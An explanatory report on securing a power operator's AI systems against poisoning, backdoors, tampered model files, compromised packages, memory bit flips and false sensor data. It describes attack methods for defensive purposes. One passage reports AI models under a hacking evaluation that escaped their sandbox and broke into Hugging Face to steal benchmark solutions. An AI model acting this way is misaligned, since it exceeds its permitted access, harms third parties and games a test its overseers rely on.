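The invented operator's own models are smaller and learn from measurements, so experiments on similar systems are more relevant to them. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) poisoned 11 attack detectors for a water-treatment plant. They used records from SWaT, a working test plant in Singapore that researchers have attacked.

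Each detector learned normal operation from 44 measurements and settings, then flagged anything unusual. The researchers added attack records to the supposedly normal training data so that the detectors would learn to accept attacks as normal. A utility could accidentally do the same by training on archives that include an old attack nobody marked.

The researchers scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are real. A perfect score is 1. Adding attack records equal to 1% of the training data cut the score of the best detector, a neural network that reads sequences of measurements, from 0.881 to about 0.440. The table compares four of the detectors across all the tests, in which the researchers altered or added records equal to up to 10% of the training data.

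| Detector | F1 with clean data | Lowest F1 with poisoned data | Attacks missed with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network reading sequences | 0.881 | 0.439 | 20% |
| Distance to the nearest known records | 0.848 | 0.200 | 23% |
| Principal component analysis, a simple statistical summary | 0.813 | 0.768 | 31% |
| Isolation forest, a set of random decision trees | 0.733 | 0.733 | 42% |

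Judged by the first column alone, the neural network is the better choice. It catches more attacks than the statistical summary when the training data is good, but the statistical summary's performance drops little when the data is bad. The choice therefore depends on how far the operator trusts its archives. Ozbek and colleagues caution that they used data from a single plant and did not try the strongest possible attacks. They also set each detector's alarm threshold with clean data, which a utility with a poisoned archive might not have.

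Some intrusion detectors store old training examples and reuse them at every update. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that one corrupted entry in the store can affect every later version of the detector.

In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models that predict the output of solar panels and other small energy sources. They used the forecasts to run four standard simulated grids. On clean inputs, the poisoned models were almost as accurate as normal ones. When the trigger appeared, the cost of running the grids rose to an average of 18.5% above the lowest possible, compared with 1.3% for a clean model. In one simulation, the forecast overestimated solar power, so the batteries charged too little beforehand and the grid had to buy electricity at peak prices.

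Two programs for spotting unusual data did no better than chance at finding the poisoned data. However, the attacker also needs to get the trigger into the live inputs, and the operator has a chance to stop this second break-in. Chen and colleagues do not state what share of the training data they poisoned, so it is hard to judge from their results how much access an attacker would need.

### A false forecast for one kind of weather

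An attacker can also use a natural weather condition as the trigger instead of inserting an artificial one. Suppose 263 of the operator's 26,280 demand records, or 1%, come from hours of freezing rain. An intruder lowers the recorded demand in each of these by 200 MW and leaves the rest unchanged.

Average demand in the file and the average forecast both fall by about 2 MW (263 × 200 / 26,280). But a flexible model learns a separate pattern for freezing rain, and all its examples of that pattern are now false, so its forecasts for those hours could be up to 200 MW too low. A simpler model that treated freezing rain like any other cold weather would make smaller errors over more hours, but it would be less accurate in normal use.

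Suppose the clean forecaster is wrong by 40 MW on average, and the operator tests the poisoned one on a year of true records, including 88 hours of freezing rain. If the errors in those hours grow to 200 MW, the average error becomes:

(8,672 × 40 + 88 × 200) / 8,760 = 41.6 MW

Ordinary retraining could easily cause an increase of 1.6 MW, so the forecaster passes. If the operator instead calculates the average error for each kind of weather, they will see that it has risen from 40 to 200 MW in freezing rain.

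This works only if the test records are correct. Operators often set aside part of the same file for testing, and here the intruder has altered that part too, so the forecaster would predict the false demand accurately and pass even the test for freezing rain. The operator therefore tests against the billing department's records, which the intruder would have had to alter separately.

A model that sorts things into categories can have high overall accuracy while failing on a rare category. If trucks make up 3% of the traffic, a model that gets every truck wrong and everything else right is still 97% accurate. Dahme (*Poisoned Acoustics*, 2026) trained a model to recognise vehicles from street recordings in Melbourne and relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars. The model then mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Checking the results for each type of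 vehicle would have exposed the attack.

Those 48 false labels were only 0.5% of the data but about a quarter of the truck recordings, so the attack was less subtle than the 0.5% figure makes it seem. Dahme tested a single small model, and other models might need more false labels. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) had already shown the same effect in other kinds of data. In one experiment with photographs, adding 126 examples raised the error rate in one group of similar images to 74%, with little effect on the rest.

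Testing by condition is harder when nobody knows which condition to test. With five temperature bands, four wind speeds, three kinds of precipitation, four seasons and six parts of the day, the operator would have 1,440 combinations and an average of only 18 records for each. If 1% of the combinations looked suspicious by chance, staff would have about 14 false leads after every retraining. It makes more sense to test the conditions in which a bad forecast would do the most damage, such as cold evenings, storms and public holidays, although an attacker who knows which conditions are tested can target others.

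### Filtering, robust training and ensembles

If false data gets past the checks on its source and history, the operator can still try to remove it or reduce its influence. The NSA and its partners recommend filtering out suspicious records before every training run and combining several models so that a single poisoned model doesn't determine the result. Researchers have also developed robust training methods, which give less weight to records that don't fit the rest of the data.

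A filter compares each record with the demand expected for that hour and season. Suppose demand usually varies by 80 MW around the expected value (one standard deviation), and the filter removes any record more than three times that amount, or 240 MW, from the expected value. A record that is 200 MW too low may then pass. Lowering the limit to 160 MW would catch many of the false records, but if demand follows a bell curve, it would also remove nearly 5% of the genuine ones, or about 1,200. Many of these would come from heatwaves and storms, when planners most need a good forecast.

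One kind of robust training fits the model, drops the record with the largest error, and fits it again. The toy forecaster from the first section shows when this works. With the last of its three records falsified as before, the first fit gives 28.6 MW per degree, with these errors:

- 5 degrees below: 57 MW
- 10 degrees below: 114 MW
- 20 degrees below (false): 71 MW

The method drops the genuine record for 10 degrees and keeps the false one. The new fit gives 25.9 MW per degree, even further from the correct value of 40.

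If the file also contains two correct records for 20 degrees below, the first fit gives 35.5 MW per degree, and the false record has by far the largest error, at 209 MW. The method drops that record and recovers exactly 40 MW per degree. Robust training can therefore work well when correct records outnumber false ones under the same conditions. For freezing rain, the operator has no correct records left, so the method cannot recover the correct value.

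An ensemble combines the predictions of several models. The operator could train one forecaster on each of its three years of data and use the middle forecast. If the intruder altered only one year, the forecasts for an hour of freezing rain might be 1,800, 2,000 and 2,000 MW, and the middle one is correct. If the intruder altered all three years, all three forecasts are 1,800 MW, which may falsely reassure staff. Each model also trains on only a third of the data, which includes fewer than 90 hours of freezing rain.

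Jagielski and colleagues tested four published defences, including two that repeatedly drop suspicious records, and found that each had limitations against attacks on a single group. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, no defence can work for models that base each answer only on the most similar records, because an attacker who controls those records controls the answer. The operator still uses a filter because it catches broken meters and careless attackers, but only outside evidence, such as the generation records, is likely to expose the 263 false records.

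An operator can also limit what a poisoned model can do. Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, attacked three kinds of neural network that decide how much each power station should produce. They trained the networks on 200 examples from a simulated grid and altered the demand figures by up to 75%. All three produced worse schedules, and two produced schedules that broke the grid's physical limits, such as the capacity of a line. The third never did, because a fixed calculation after the neural network moves every answer back within the limits. Since those limits aren't learned from data, poisoned data can't remove them, though it can still make the system expensive to run.

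## Checking model files and weights

An attacker can alter or replace a model file after training, even if the training data was clean. Two of the invented operator's systems, the fault predictor and the assistant, also use models that other companies trained. The operator therefore takes every new model and every new version through seven steps.

1. Get the model from a known source, using an address from the contract or the developer's own site. Attackers sometimes publish models under names that look almost right.
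2. Verify the developer's signature.
3. Load the model in a format that can't run code.
4. Scan the software it needs for known flaws and malicious versions.
5. Test it on an isolated machine that has no network connection and no real passwords.
6. Record the hash of the approved files on a server that the model's own machine can't write to.
7. Recompute the hash at every start, and refuse to load the model if it differs.

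The last step is quick, since hashing a 60-gigabyte language model at 1 gigabyte per second takes a minute. Banerjee and Aarne recommend also rechecking models while they are in service, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel, because an intruder who controls the server could make ordinary software report a match. They also warn that an attacker might replace the system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives before each request, instead of changing the weights. A malicious prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor, so the operator hashes the assistant's prompt and settings along with its weights.

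Two people must approve each new model. Following Banerjee and Aarne, the log records who approved the model, which tests the approvers ran and how they expect it to behave.

### Files that run code when opened

Many developers save their models as pickle files, a general format for saving objects in the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and an instruction can call almost any function on the computer, including one that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. Opening a tampered pickle file in the usual way runs the attacker's code with the user's permissions, before the model makes any predictions. The attacker doesn't need to exploit a software flaw, because pickle is designed to run the instructions in the file.

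Safer formats, such as Safetensors, hold only numbers and labels. The file starts with an index that gives the name, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The loading program copies the weights into memory without running any code from the file.

-Saving a model as a Safetensors file doesn't correct wrong weights. The poisoned toy forecaster would still predict 1,771 MW for an evening that needs 2,000 MW if the operator saved it in this format. A model also comes with other files, such as its configuration and sometimes its own Python code. According to Hive Security, the "trust_remote_code" setting lets a downloaded model run such code. The operator keeps this setting off. If a model won't work without it, engineers read the code first and keep their own copy of the version they read.

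If a vendor supplies only a pickle file, an engineer can open it on an isolated machine, convert it to a safer format, transfer only the converted file and then wipe the machine. The first test of even a Safetensors file should be in isolation, because a malformed file could exploit any bug in the loading program.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the best-known site for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to get into its internal systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the dataset made one of the company's servers run code in two ways, through a loading program that accepted code from the dataset and through a template in the dataset's configuration. The intruder then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend.

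Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking skills on the ExploitGym benchmark, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that fetched packages for them and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's solutions and broke in to get them.

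The evidence suggests that the models altered no public model files. The first disclosure reported no sign of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site), and said the company had checked its published packages and container images and found them clean. Hugging Face's fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July and covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to the summary that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the test. No other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

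These findings are the victim's own, but they fit the motive, because altering a model would not have helped anyone cheat on the test. According to the same summary, the intruder moved into Hugging Face's "source-control supply chain", the systems that manage its code, so an attacker who wanted to tamper with something might have been able to.

An operator that recorded its model's hash in June can download the model again and compare hashes to see whether the files have changed, without relying on Hugging Face's assurance. An operator that first downloaded the model during the breach has no earlier hash, but it could check the developer's signature instead, provided that the developer signed the files before uploading them and Hugging Face never held the signing key.

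### A compromised software package

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program send requests to many language models. Developers download it about 3 million times a day, according to InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026). On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on the Python Package Index (PyPI), where most Python developers get their packages. InfoQ reports more than 40,000 downloads of a compromised version.

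PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that the malware ran on installation, collected credentials and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists the malware's targets, including cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys engineers use to log in to servers. Companies often use LiteLLM to build a gateway, much like the one between the invented operator's assistant and everything else. A gateway holds many of these credentials, so malware installed there would be especially damaging.

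LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it ran during its release process. Attackers had compromised Trivy and apparently used it to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials. They then uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI. They did not change the code in LiteLLM's public repository, so an engineer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

Scanning for known malicious versions would not have helped in the first few minutes either, because nobody had reported these versions yet. A better defence is pinning, which means naming the exact version to install. LiteLLM's official container image had pinned dependencies and was unaffected, while people who installed the latest version could get the malware. Pinning the file's hash as well protects against someone replacing the file without changing its version number.

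The operator also waits a week before installing a new version of any package. LiteLLM reported that PyPI quarantined the malicious versions of its package after about 40 minutes, but LiteLLM told everyone who had installed or upgraded it during a period of more than five hours to check their systems. A week's wait would have been long enough to avoid those versions. Urgent security fixes skip the wait but still go through the isolated test.

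### How model signing works

A model may consist of dozens of files, and an attacker could do damage by changing any of them. A standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) therefore covers them all with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented the standard in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* on behalf of a group that included Google and NVIDIA.

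The signing program computes a hash of every file and writes the hashes into a list called a manifest. The developer signs the manifest and publishes it with the model. The operator's program checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. NVIDIA, which signs its own models this way, notes that the check verifies the weights, configuration and tokenizer (which splits text into pieces for a language model) as a unit. An attacker therefore can't combine genuine weights with a configuration from a different release.

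The standard leaves open who holds the secret key.

| Method | Who holds the secret key | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Key pair | The developer, for years | The key, or control of the system that signs with it |
| Company certificates | Individual staff or servers, with a central authority vouching for them | One of their keys, or control of the authority |
| Sigstore | The signer, for a few minutes | The signer's login, or control of Sigstore itself |

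Sigstore is a free public signing service. The signer logs in with an ordinary account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account. Google (2023) recommended it for models because developers find long-lived keys hard to manage and often leak them. However, using Sigstore makes the account more valuable to an attacker.

Sigstore also records each signature in a public append-only log. An attacker who takes over a developer's account can sign a tampered model, but the signature will appear in the log. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises developers to watch for signatures they didn't make. Google (2025) adds that the log prevents split-view attacks, in which one customer gets a different model from everyone else. This matters to a power company because a state might target it specifically.

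If an attacker gets control of the signing key or account, the tampered model passes verification at every customer until somebody notices. The operator then needs its own records to work out which models to distrust. If the developer announces in June that someone stole its key in March, the operator stops trusting the key, looks up every model it accepted since March, and goes back to the last version from before the theft, whose hash it recorded at the time. If the developer can't say when the theft happened, the operator has to treat every model signed with that key as suspect.

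The fictional operator adds its own signature to the model after the isolated test, and its plant servers load only models with that signature. A stolen supplier key is therefore not enough to get a model into the plant. The operator keeps its private key in a tamper-resistant device that two people must unlock together. They also check the model's hash on a separate screen, in case an intruder controls the signing system.

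As Sharif points out in a proposal for a broader scheme, signing stored files doesn't cover the training data or the model's outputs, so a developer could sign a backdoored model in good faith.

### Signature algorithms for equipment that lasts decades

If someone breaks the signature algorithm used by a controller that has to last until 2050, they can sign any update and the controller will install it.

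Two results from 2026 show how this could happen. The first was an AI-assisted attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US post-quantum standard that had survived two years of expert study. The attack took 60 hours to find, cost about $100,000, and effectively halved the scheme's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each lost bit halves the attacker's work, so a scheme that falls from 128 bits to 64 becomes about 18 billion billion times easier to break. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

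The second result concerns RSA, which many devices use to check updates. An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who can work out the primes can forge signatures. In September 2026 PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that researchers had found the primes of an 896-bit test number.

Most current equipment uses RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits. By the usual formula for the number field sieve, the standard factoring method, factoring a 2,048-bit key takes tens of billions of times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. A 1,024-bit key, which some old devices still use, takes only about 30 times as much. The operator should replace the 1,024-bit keys now, or isolate the devices if it can't. The 2,048-bit and longer keys appear safe from this method, but a large enough quantum computer would break them.

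The HAWK case is a reason to choose new equipment that uses only finished standards. NIST published two for post-quantum signatures in 2024, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. ML-DSA is the general-purpose choice, and its security depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA depends only on the security of hash functions, which cryptographers understand better. Its signatures are larger, at 7,856 bytes or more, compared with 256 for 2,048-bit RSA. The extra size is negligible for a 60-gigabyte model but could be a problem for a small controller.

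No one can promise that either will stay secure until 2050, so the operator asks for two more things when it buys equipment. The device should require two signatures based on different mathematics, for example one of each kind, so that an attacker has to break both. The operator should also be able to replace an algorithm without replacing the device. After a replacement, the device must refuse the old algorithm, or an attacker who can break it could still forge signatures.

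The hashes that the operator recorded when it accepted its models don't depend on any signature algorithm. If RSA were broken, the operator could still use them to check that those models were unchanged, but it couldn't safely accept new models signed with RSA.

### Testing a finished model for backdoors

Banerjee and Aarne divide tests for backdoors into black-box methods, which look for suspicious outputs, and white-box methods, which look for suspicious patterns in the weights. They consider both significantly underdeveloped.

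Black-box testing could find the trigger from the previous section, three temperature readings of exactly 7.77 °C, by trying every possible sequence. If temperatures range from −20 to 40 °C in steps of 0.01, there are 6,001 possible readings and 6,001³, or about 216 billion, sequences of three. A computer that makes a million forecasts a second could try them all in two and a half days. The forecast would collapse for one sequence and look normal for neighbouring sequences. But if the trigger were six readings long, trying every sequence would take the same computer about 1.5 billion years.

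Testers therefore take shortcuts. Some programs look for a small change that pushes many different inputs towards the same wrong answer. Others look for parts of a neural network that stay inactive on ordinary data, which might contain a backdoor. These programs can catch simple backdoors, but an attacker who knows the test can design a backdoor that it misses.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that when a customer hires an outside company to train a model, the company can plant some backdoors that no practical test can detect.

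The first applies to any model that sorts inputs into categories. The dishonest trainer adds a hidden part that changes the model's answer when small details of the input together encode a valid digital signature. A tester who can only try inputs and look at outputs would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor. The proof assumes that the tester has only realistic computing power and that secure signatures exist. An operator that relies on signatures to protect its model files already accepts the second assumption.

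Someone who can read the whole model might spot the signature check. The second result rules out such detection for certain simple models, including those that use random Fourier features. Training these models starts with random numbers, which the dishonest trainer chooses so that they look random but hide a pattern. Even a tester with all the weights and training data can't tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one, as long as a particular mathematical problem about lattices is as hard as cryptographers believe.

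The second proof doesn't cover large language models or most of the networks an operator would use. The theorem also doesn't show that such backdoors are common, or that an outsider who can only poison some data could plant one. But it means that a clean test result isn't enough to show that a model from a distrusted supplier has no backdoor.

The operator has a better option for its forecaster because it controls the training. Two engineers can train the model separately, on different machines, from the same signed data and starting numbers they draw together. If the resulting files have the same hash, a tampered training program on one machine can't have changed the result. Training a large model twice rarely produces identical weights, and Banerjee and Aarne call for research into repeatable training. The forecaster is small enough to train on an ordinary processor, where engineers can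 switch off most sources of variation. They can also keep a copy of the weights after every training step. Banerjee and Aarne expect this to be impractical for the largest models, but for a 2-megabyte model trained for 5,000 steps, the copies take up only 10 gigabytes.

The operator can't do any of this for the assistant, because the developer trained it on far more computers than the operator owns. The operator can compare the assistant's answers with those of a model from a different developer, which is less likely to have the same backdoor, but it relies mainly on keeping the assistant's permissions narrow.

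### Changed bits in memory

A model can also malfunction when its stored file is intact. The computer copies the weights into memory before using them, and a fault or an attack can change that copy.

Computers often store a weight as 16 bits. One bit gives the sign, five give the number's size to the nearest power of two below it, and ten give its exact value within that range. Changing the last of the ten value bits turns a weight of 0.5 into about 0.5005, which hardly matters, but changing the first of the five size bits turns it into 32,768. In the toy forecaster, changing that same size bit would turn the weight of 40 MW per degree into 0.0006. The forecast for an evening 20 degrees below the threshold would drop from 2,000 MW to 1,200 MW.

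Bits sometimes change by accident, such as when radiation hits a memory chip. An attacker can also change them deliberately with a technique called Rowhammer. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows of cells, and accessing one row very rapidly can make charge leak from neighbouring rows. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed in *GPUHammer* that Rowhammer works on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models.

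Researchers found eight bits they could change on an NVIDIA A6000, a common workstation GPU. They then attacked five well-known image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. The attacking program took turns on the GPU with the model and never touched the model's file. Changing a single bit cut the models' average accuracy from about 71% to less than 0.1%.

That is the worst result of 50 attempts on each model, which took about half an hour. Of the four bits they tried, the two that affected the size of a weight caused this collapse, and the other two had almost no effect. The attack did much less harm to models with 32-bit weights, because none of the bits it could change were in the most damaging position. No bits changed on two other NVIDIA GPUs. The experiment also required error correction to be off, as it was by default on this kind of GPU.

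Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with each block of data so the hardware can repair one wrong bit and detect two. Lin and colleagues found that on the A6000 it used about 6.5% of the memory and slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%. The invented operator's forecaster runs for an hour a day, so it would finish at most about six minutes later. That delay is worth accepting even without an attacker, because error correction also repairs accidental faults.

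Error correction is no longer a complete defence. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that changed hundreds of times as many bits as the best earlier one, leaving two or three wrong bits in some blocks. About once an hour, the A6000 with error correction on had an error that it could detect but not repair, and each one left the GPU unusable until a reset. In rarer cases, three bits changed together and the hardware missed the error. The researchers also used such errors to gain full control of the computer.

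In both experiments, the attacker could already run programs on the same GPU. A cloud customer who shares a GPU with strangers may be exposed to such an attack, but the invented operator's GPUs run only its own models. An intruder would first have to get a program onto one of its servers, perhaps through a package like the compromised LiteLLM.

Rechecking the file's hash won't reveal a changed bit in memory, because the file hasn't changed. The operator therefore loads a fresh copy of the forecaster every day and restarts the fault predictor every night. Before each day's forecast, the forecaster also predicts demand for 20 past days, and a separate program checks that these predictions exactly match those from when the operator approved the model. A changed bit could still affect today's forecast without affecting any of those 20 predictions, so the operator includes the coldest evenings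 on record, when an error would do the most harm.

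## Checking sensor readings and documents while the system runs

An attacker can make a model give wrong answers by altering its live inputs, even if its training data and weights are intact. Suppose tomorrow evening will be −5 °C, but an intruder changes the weather file to 0 °C. The toy forecaster, with its correct weight of 40 MW per degree, then predicts 1,200 + 15 × 40 = 1,800 MW when customers will need 2,000 MW. Checking the model's hash or signature won't reveal the change, because the model itself is unaltered.

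The operator therefore also has to check readings and documents as they arrive. Power engineers have checked readings from the grid's meters for decades, and they can calculate exactly which false readings their usual test misses.

### How state estimation works

State estimation infers the condition of a whole grid from many imperfect meter readings. The MISO program that failed on the day of the 2003 blackout was a state estimator. Operators use these estimates to work out whether the grid could survive losing a line or power station, and AI tools that monitor the grid may use them too.

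A simplified, linear version starts from this equation:

z = Hx + e

- z is the list of m meter readings.
- x is the list of n unknown quantities that describe the grid, usually the voltage angles at its nodes. In the simplified version, the power on a line depends on the difference between the angles at its two ends.
- H is a table of numbers with m rows and n columns. It converts x into the readings that perfect meters would show, and it depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties.
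- e is the list of meter errors.

The least-squares estimate, written x̂, is the x that fits the readings best:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W is a table of weights that gives accurate meters more influence. Each meter's weight is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. The ᵀ means swapping rows and columns, and the ⁻¹ means taking the inverse, the equivalent of division for such tables.

To look for bad data, the program computes the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual meter readings and those expected if the estimate were right. It squares the entries, adds them up and takes the square root. If the result is above a threshold, τ, the program raises an alarm. Engineers choose τ according to how many false alarms they will accept.

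As a simple example, suppose two parallel lines connect the same two substations, and the second always carries twice as much power as the first. The only unknown, x, is the power on the first line in MW, so H = (1, 2). The meters are equally accurate, so the weights cancel and the estimate of x is (z₁ + 2z₂) / (1² + 2²). The true value of x is 10 MW, and the alarm threshold is 0.5.

| | Readings | Estimate | Residual | Size of residual |
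|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10.1 and 19.9 | 9.98 | (0.12, −0.06) | 0.13 |
| 1 MW added to the first meter | 11.1 and 19.9 | 10.18 | (0.92, −0.46) | 1.03 |
| 1 MW added to the first, 2 MW to the second | 11.1 and 21.9 | 10.98 | (0.12, −0.06) | 0.13 |

Adding 1 MW to the first meter's reading alone shifts the estimate by 0.2 MW and adds (0.8, −0.4) to the residual, which sets off the alarm. Adding 1 MW to the first reading and 2 MW to the second shifts the estimate by 1 MW and leaves the residual unchanged.

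### Why some false readings pass the test

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same trick works on any grid in the linear version. Let a be the list of amounts that the attacker adds to the readings, and let c be any list of errors that the attacker wants in the estimate. If a = Hc, the new estimate is x̂ + c, and the new residual is:

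(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the old residual, so if the true readings passed the test, the false ones pass too. The attacker can make c as large as they like. Engineers already had tests for several related errors at once, but those also assumed that bad readings would increase the residual.

To carry out the attack, the attacker has to know H, which power companies normally keep secret, and alter the right readings before the program uses them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both are difficult, but warn against assuming that either is impossible. Operators can make H harder to learn by guarding their network diagrams.

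In simulations of a 300-node grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker who wanted to introduce a chosen error into one unknown quantity usually had to alter only 10 meters. Attacks are harder when the attacker can't choose which meters to alter. An attacker who controlled a random 30% of the meters had about a 60% chance of finding any undetectable attack on that grid, and about a 10% chance on a 118-node grid.

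The residual test is still a common first line of defence, according to *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026). The paper also gives the attack for the full, nonlinear equations that describe real grids. The attacker shifts the readings by the difference between what the false state would produce and what the true state produces. To calculate that difference, they need to know the grid's current state as well as its layout.

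### Protecting the right meters

In the toy case, securing the second meter removes the undetectable attack. That attack adds c to the first reading and 2c to the second, so if the attacker can't change the second reading, c must be zero. They can still alter the first reading alone, but with the readings in the table they could shift the estimate by at most about 0.14 MW without triggering an alarm.

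Securing the first meter instead would also prevent the undetectable attack. But an attacker who altered only the second reading could then shift the estimate by up to about 0.57 MW, because that meter has more influence on it. An operator who can protect only one meter should therefore choose the second.

Protection gets more expensive on a larger grid. Liu and colleagues proved that on a grid with m meters and n unknown angles, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always construct an undetectable attack. To rule out such attacks entirely, the operator must therefore protect at least n meters, and not every set of n meters is enough. The 300-node grid has 299 unknown angles (one node serves as the reference), so its operator must protect at least 299 of its 1,122 meters. An operator could instead protect only the most important quantities, and *Graphical Methods for Defense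 Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) presents methods for finding the cheapest set of meters that does this.

Protecting a meter requires a locked enclosure as well as signed readings, because a signature can't reveal that the sensor was tampered with. Many old meters can't produce signatures.

### Small changes that mislead a forecaster

An attacker can also sometimes find small changes to a learned model's inputs that cause a large error, even though random changes of the same size would have little effect. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial. Unlike poisoned training records, they affect a model that is already in service.

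Suppose a more complicated version of the forecaster uses 24 hourly temperatures. A rise of 1 °C in any of 16 of them lowers the forecast by 5 MW, and the same rise in any of the other eight increases it by 5 MW. If every hour is 1 °C warmer, the forecast falls by (16 − 8) × 5 = 40 MW, the same as in the toy model.

A 1 °C change in any of the 24 temperatures changes the forecast by 5 MW. Random errors of about 1 °C partly cancel out and typically change the forecast by √24 × 5, or about 24 MW. An attacker who knows the model can raise the 16 temperatures that reduce the forecast when they rise, and lower the other eight. The forecast then falls by 24 × 5 = 120 MW, although no temperature is wrong by more than 1 °C.

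Testing a model with random errors can make it seem more secure than it is. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) added random temperature errors of about 2 °C, typical for a day-ahead weather forecast, to the inputs of a model that predicts electricity demand in California. The model's performance fell by less than 10%. This is good evidence that the model can cope with ordinary errors in weather forecasts, but weak evidence that it can cope with deliberate changes to its inputs.

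Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, tested how deliberate changes to input data affect neural networks that forecast demand from the past 72 hours of data. They altered only the weather data, which often comes from outside suppliers and is easier to intercept than the operator's own measurements. Their program calculated how strongly each weather entry affected the forecast and changed only the most influential entries.

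The researchers then used the false forecasts to plan how to restore power after a blackout on a simulated local network. The network was divided into four microgrids, sections that can run by themselves, and the plan reconnected customers in stages.

| Microgrid | Altered entries needed to make the plan fail | Demand left without power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plan never failed | None |
| 2 | 6 | 21.6% |
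| 3 | 8 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 81.0% |

A standard attack that altered 72 entries did only slightly more damage to microgrid 4, leaving 86.3% of its demand without power.

A forecasting error of less than 1% can cause such a failure. In a run with eight altered entries, the plan for the second stage in microgrid 4 assumed 2,822 kilowatts (kW) of demand, but the true figure was 2,844 kW. The local power sources could not pick up the extra 22 kW in one step. An error of 21 kW in the first stage had done no harm because those sources could still adjust. The false forecasts also left the order of reconnection unchanged, so an engineer who checked only the order would have found nothing odd.

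These results come from a simulated network when it is most fragile. In normal operation, a 1% error would cost the invented operator about $12,000 an evening in reserves. The operator should therefore be most suspicious of its weather data after a blackout, when it has the least margin for error.

Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, found milder effects. They simulated factories that save money by shifting production to hours when a model predicts cheap electricity, and altered that model's inputs. When the changes were small and hard for a person to notice, the factories kept about 90% of the savings. The direction of the changes mattered more than their size. The attacks did not take the factories' own scheduling into account, so an attack that did might do more harm.

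### Checks on live readings

A check that accepts only weather data within a plausible range catches broken equipment and careless attackers, but a careful attacker can run the same check before sending false data. Kortmann and Cramer removed solar power at night and negative wind power from their false inputs so that the inputs would pass such a check.

A rate limit rejects readings that change faster than the equipment can. If a transformer's oil can't heat or cool by more than 1 °C a minute, a sudden drop of 20 °C must be false. But an attacker who lowers the reported temperature by 0.1 °C a minute produces the same 20 °C drop in 200 minutes without exceeding the limit.

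Limiting the rate of requests to the model also helps. An attacker who can't see inside a forecaster can still find its weak points by nudging each input up and down and watching the forecast. With 24 temperatures as inputs, this takes 48 requests, or 12 days if the server accepts only four a day. The limit doesn't help if the attacker has stolen a copy of the model or trained a similar one.

Independent sensors force an attacker to falsify more readings. The operator could also buy weather data from a second supplier and compare the two, but forecasts can easily differ by 2 °C without any tampering, so the operator can't treat every difference of that size as an attack. Yet changes of 2 °C in the worst directions would lower the complicated forecaster's prediction by 240 MW. Both suppliers may also rely on the same national weather service, in which case their agreement wouldn't show that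 the data is correct. If they disagree, the operator still has to find out which one is wrong.

The operator can also run the toy model, which uses only the day's average temperature, alongside the complicated one. The attack that lowers the complicated model's forecast by 240 MW raises the average temperature by 0.67 °C, because the 16 increases and eight decreases partly cancel out. The toy model's forecast falls by only 27 MW. A gap of 213 MW between two models that normally roughly agree is a good reason to check the data. The comparison is least useful in unusual weather, when the toy model is often wrong and the models may disagree without any tampering.

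Any such comparison needs an alarm threshold, and changes that stay below it go undetected. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, measured how much room this leaves an attacker against a model that forecasts one large customer's electricity use 12 hours ahead. They assumed that the attacker knew both the model and the threshold, and kept every change small enough to avoid an alarm.

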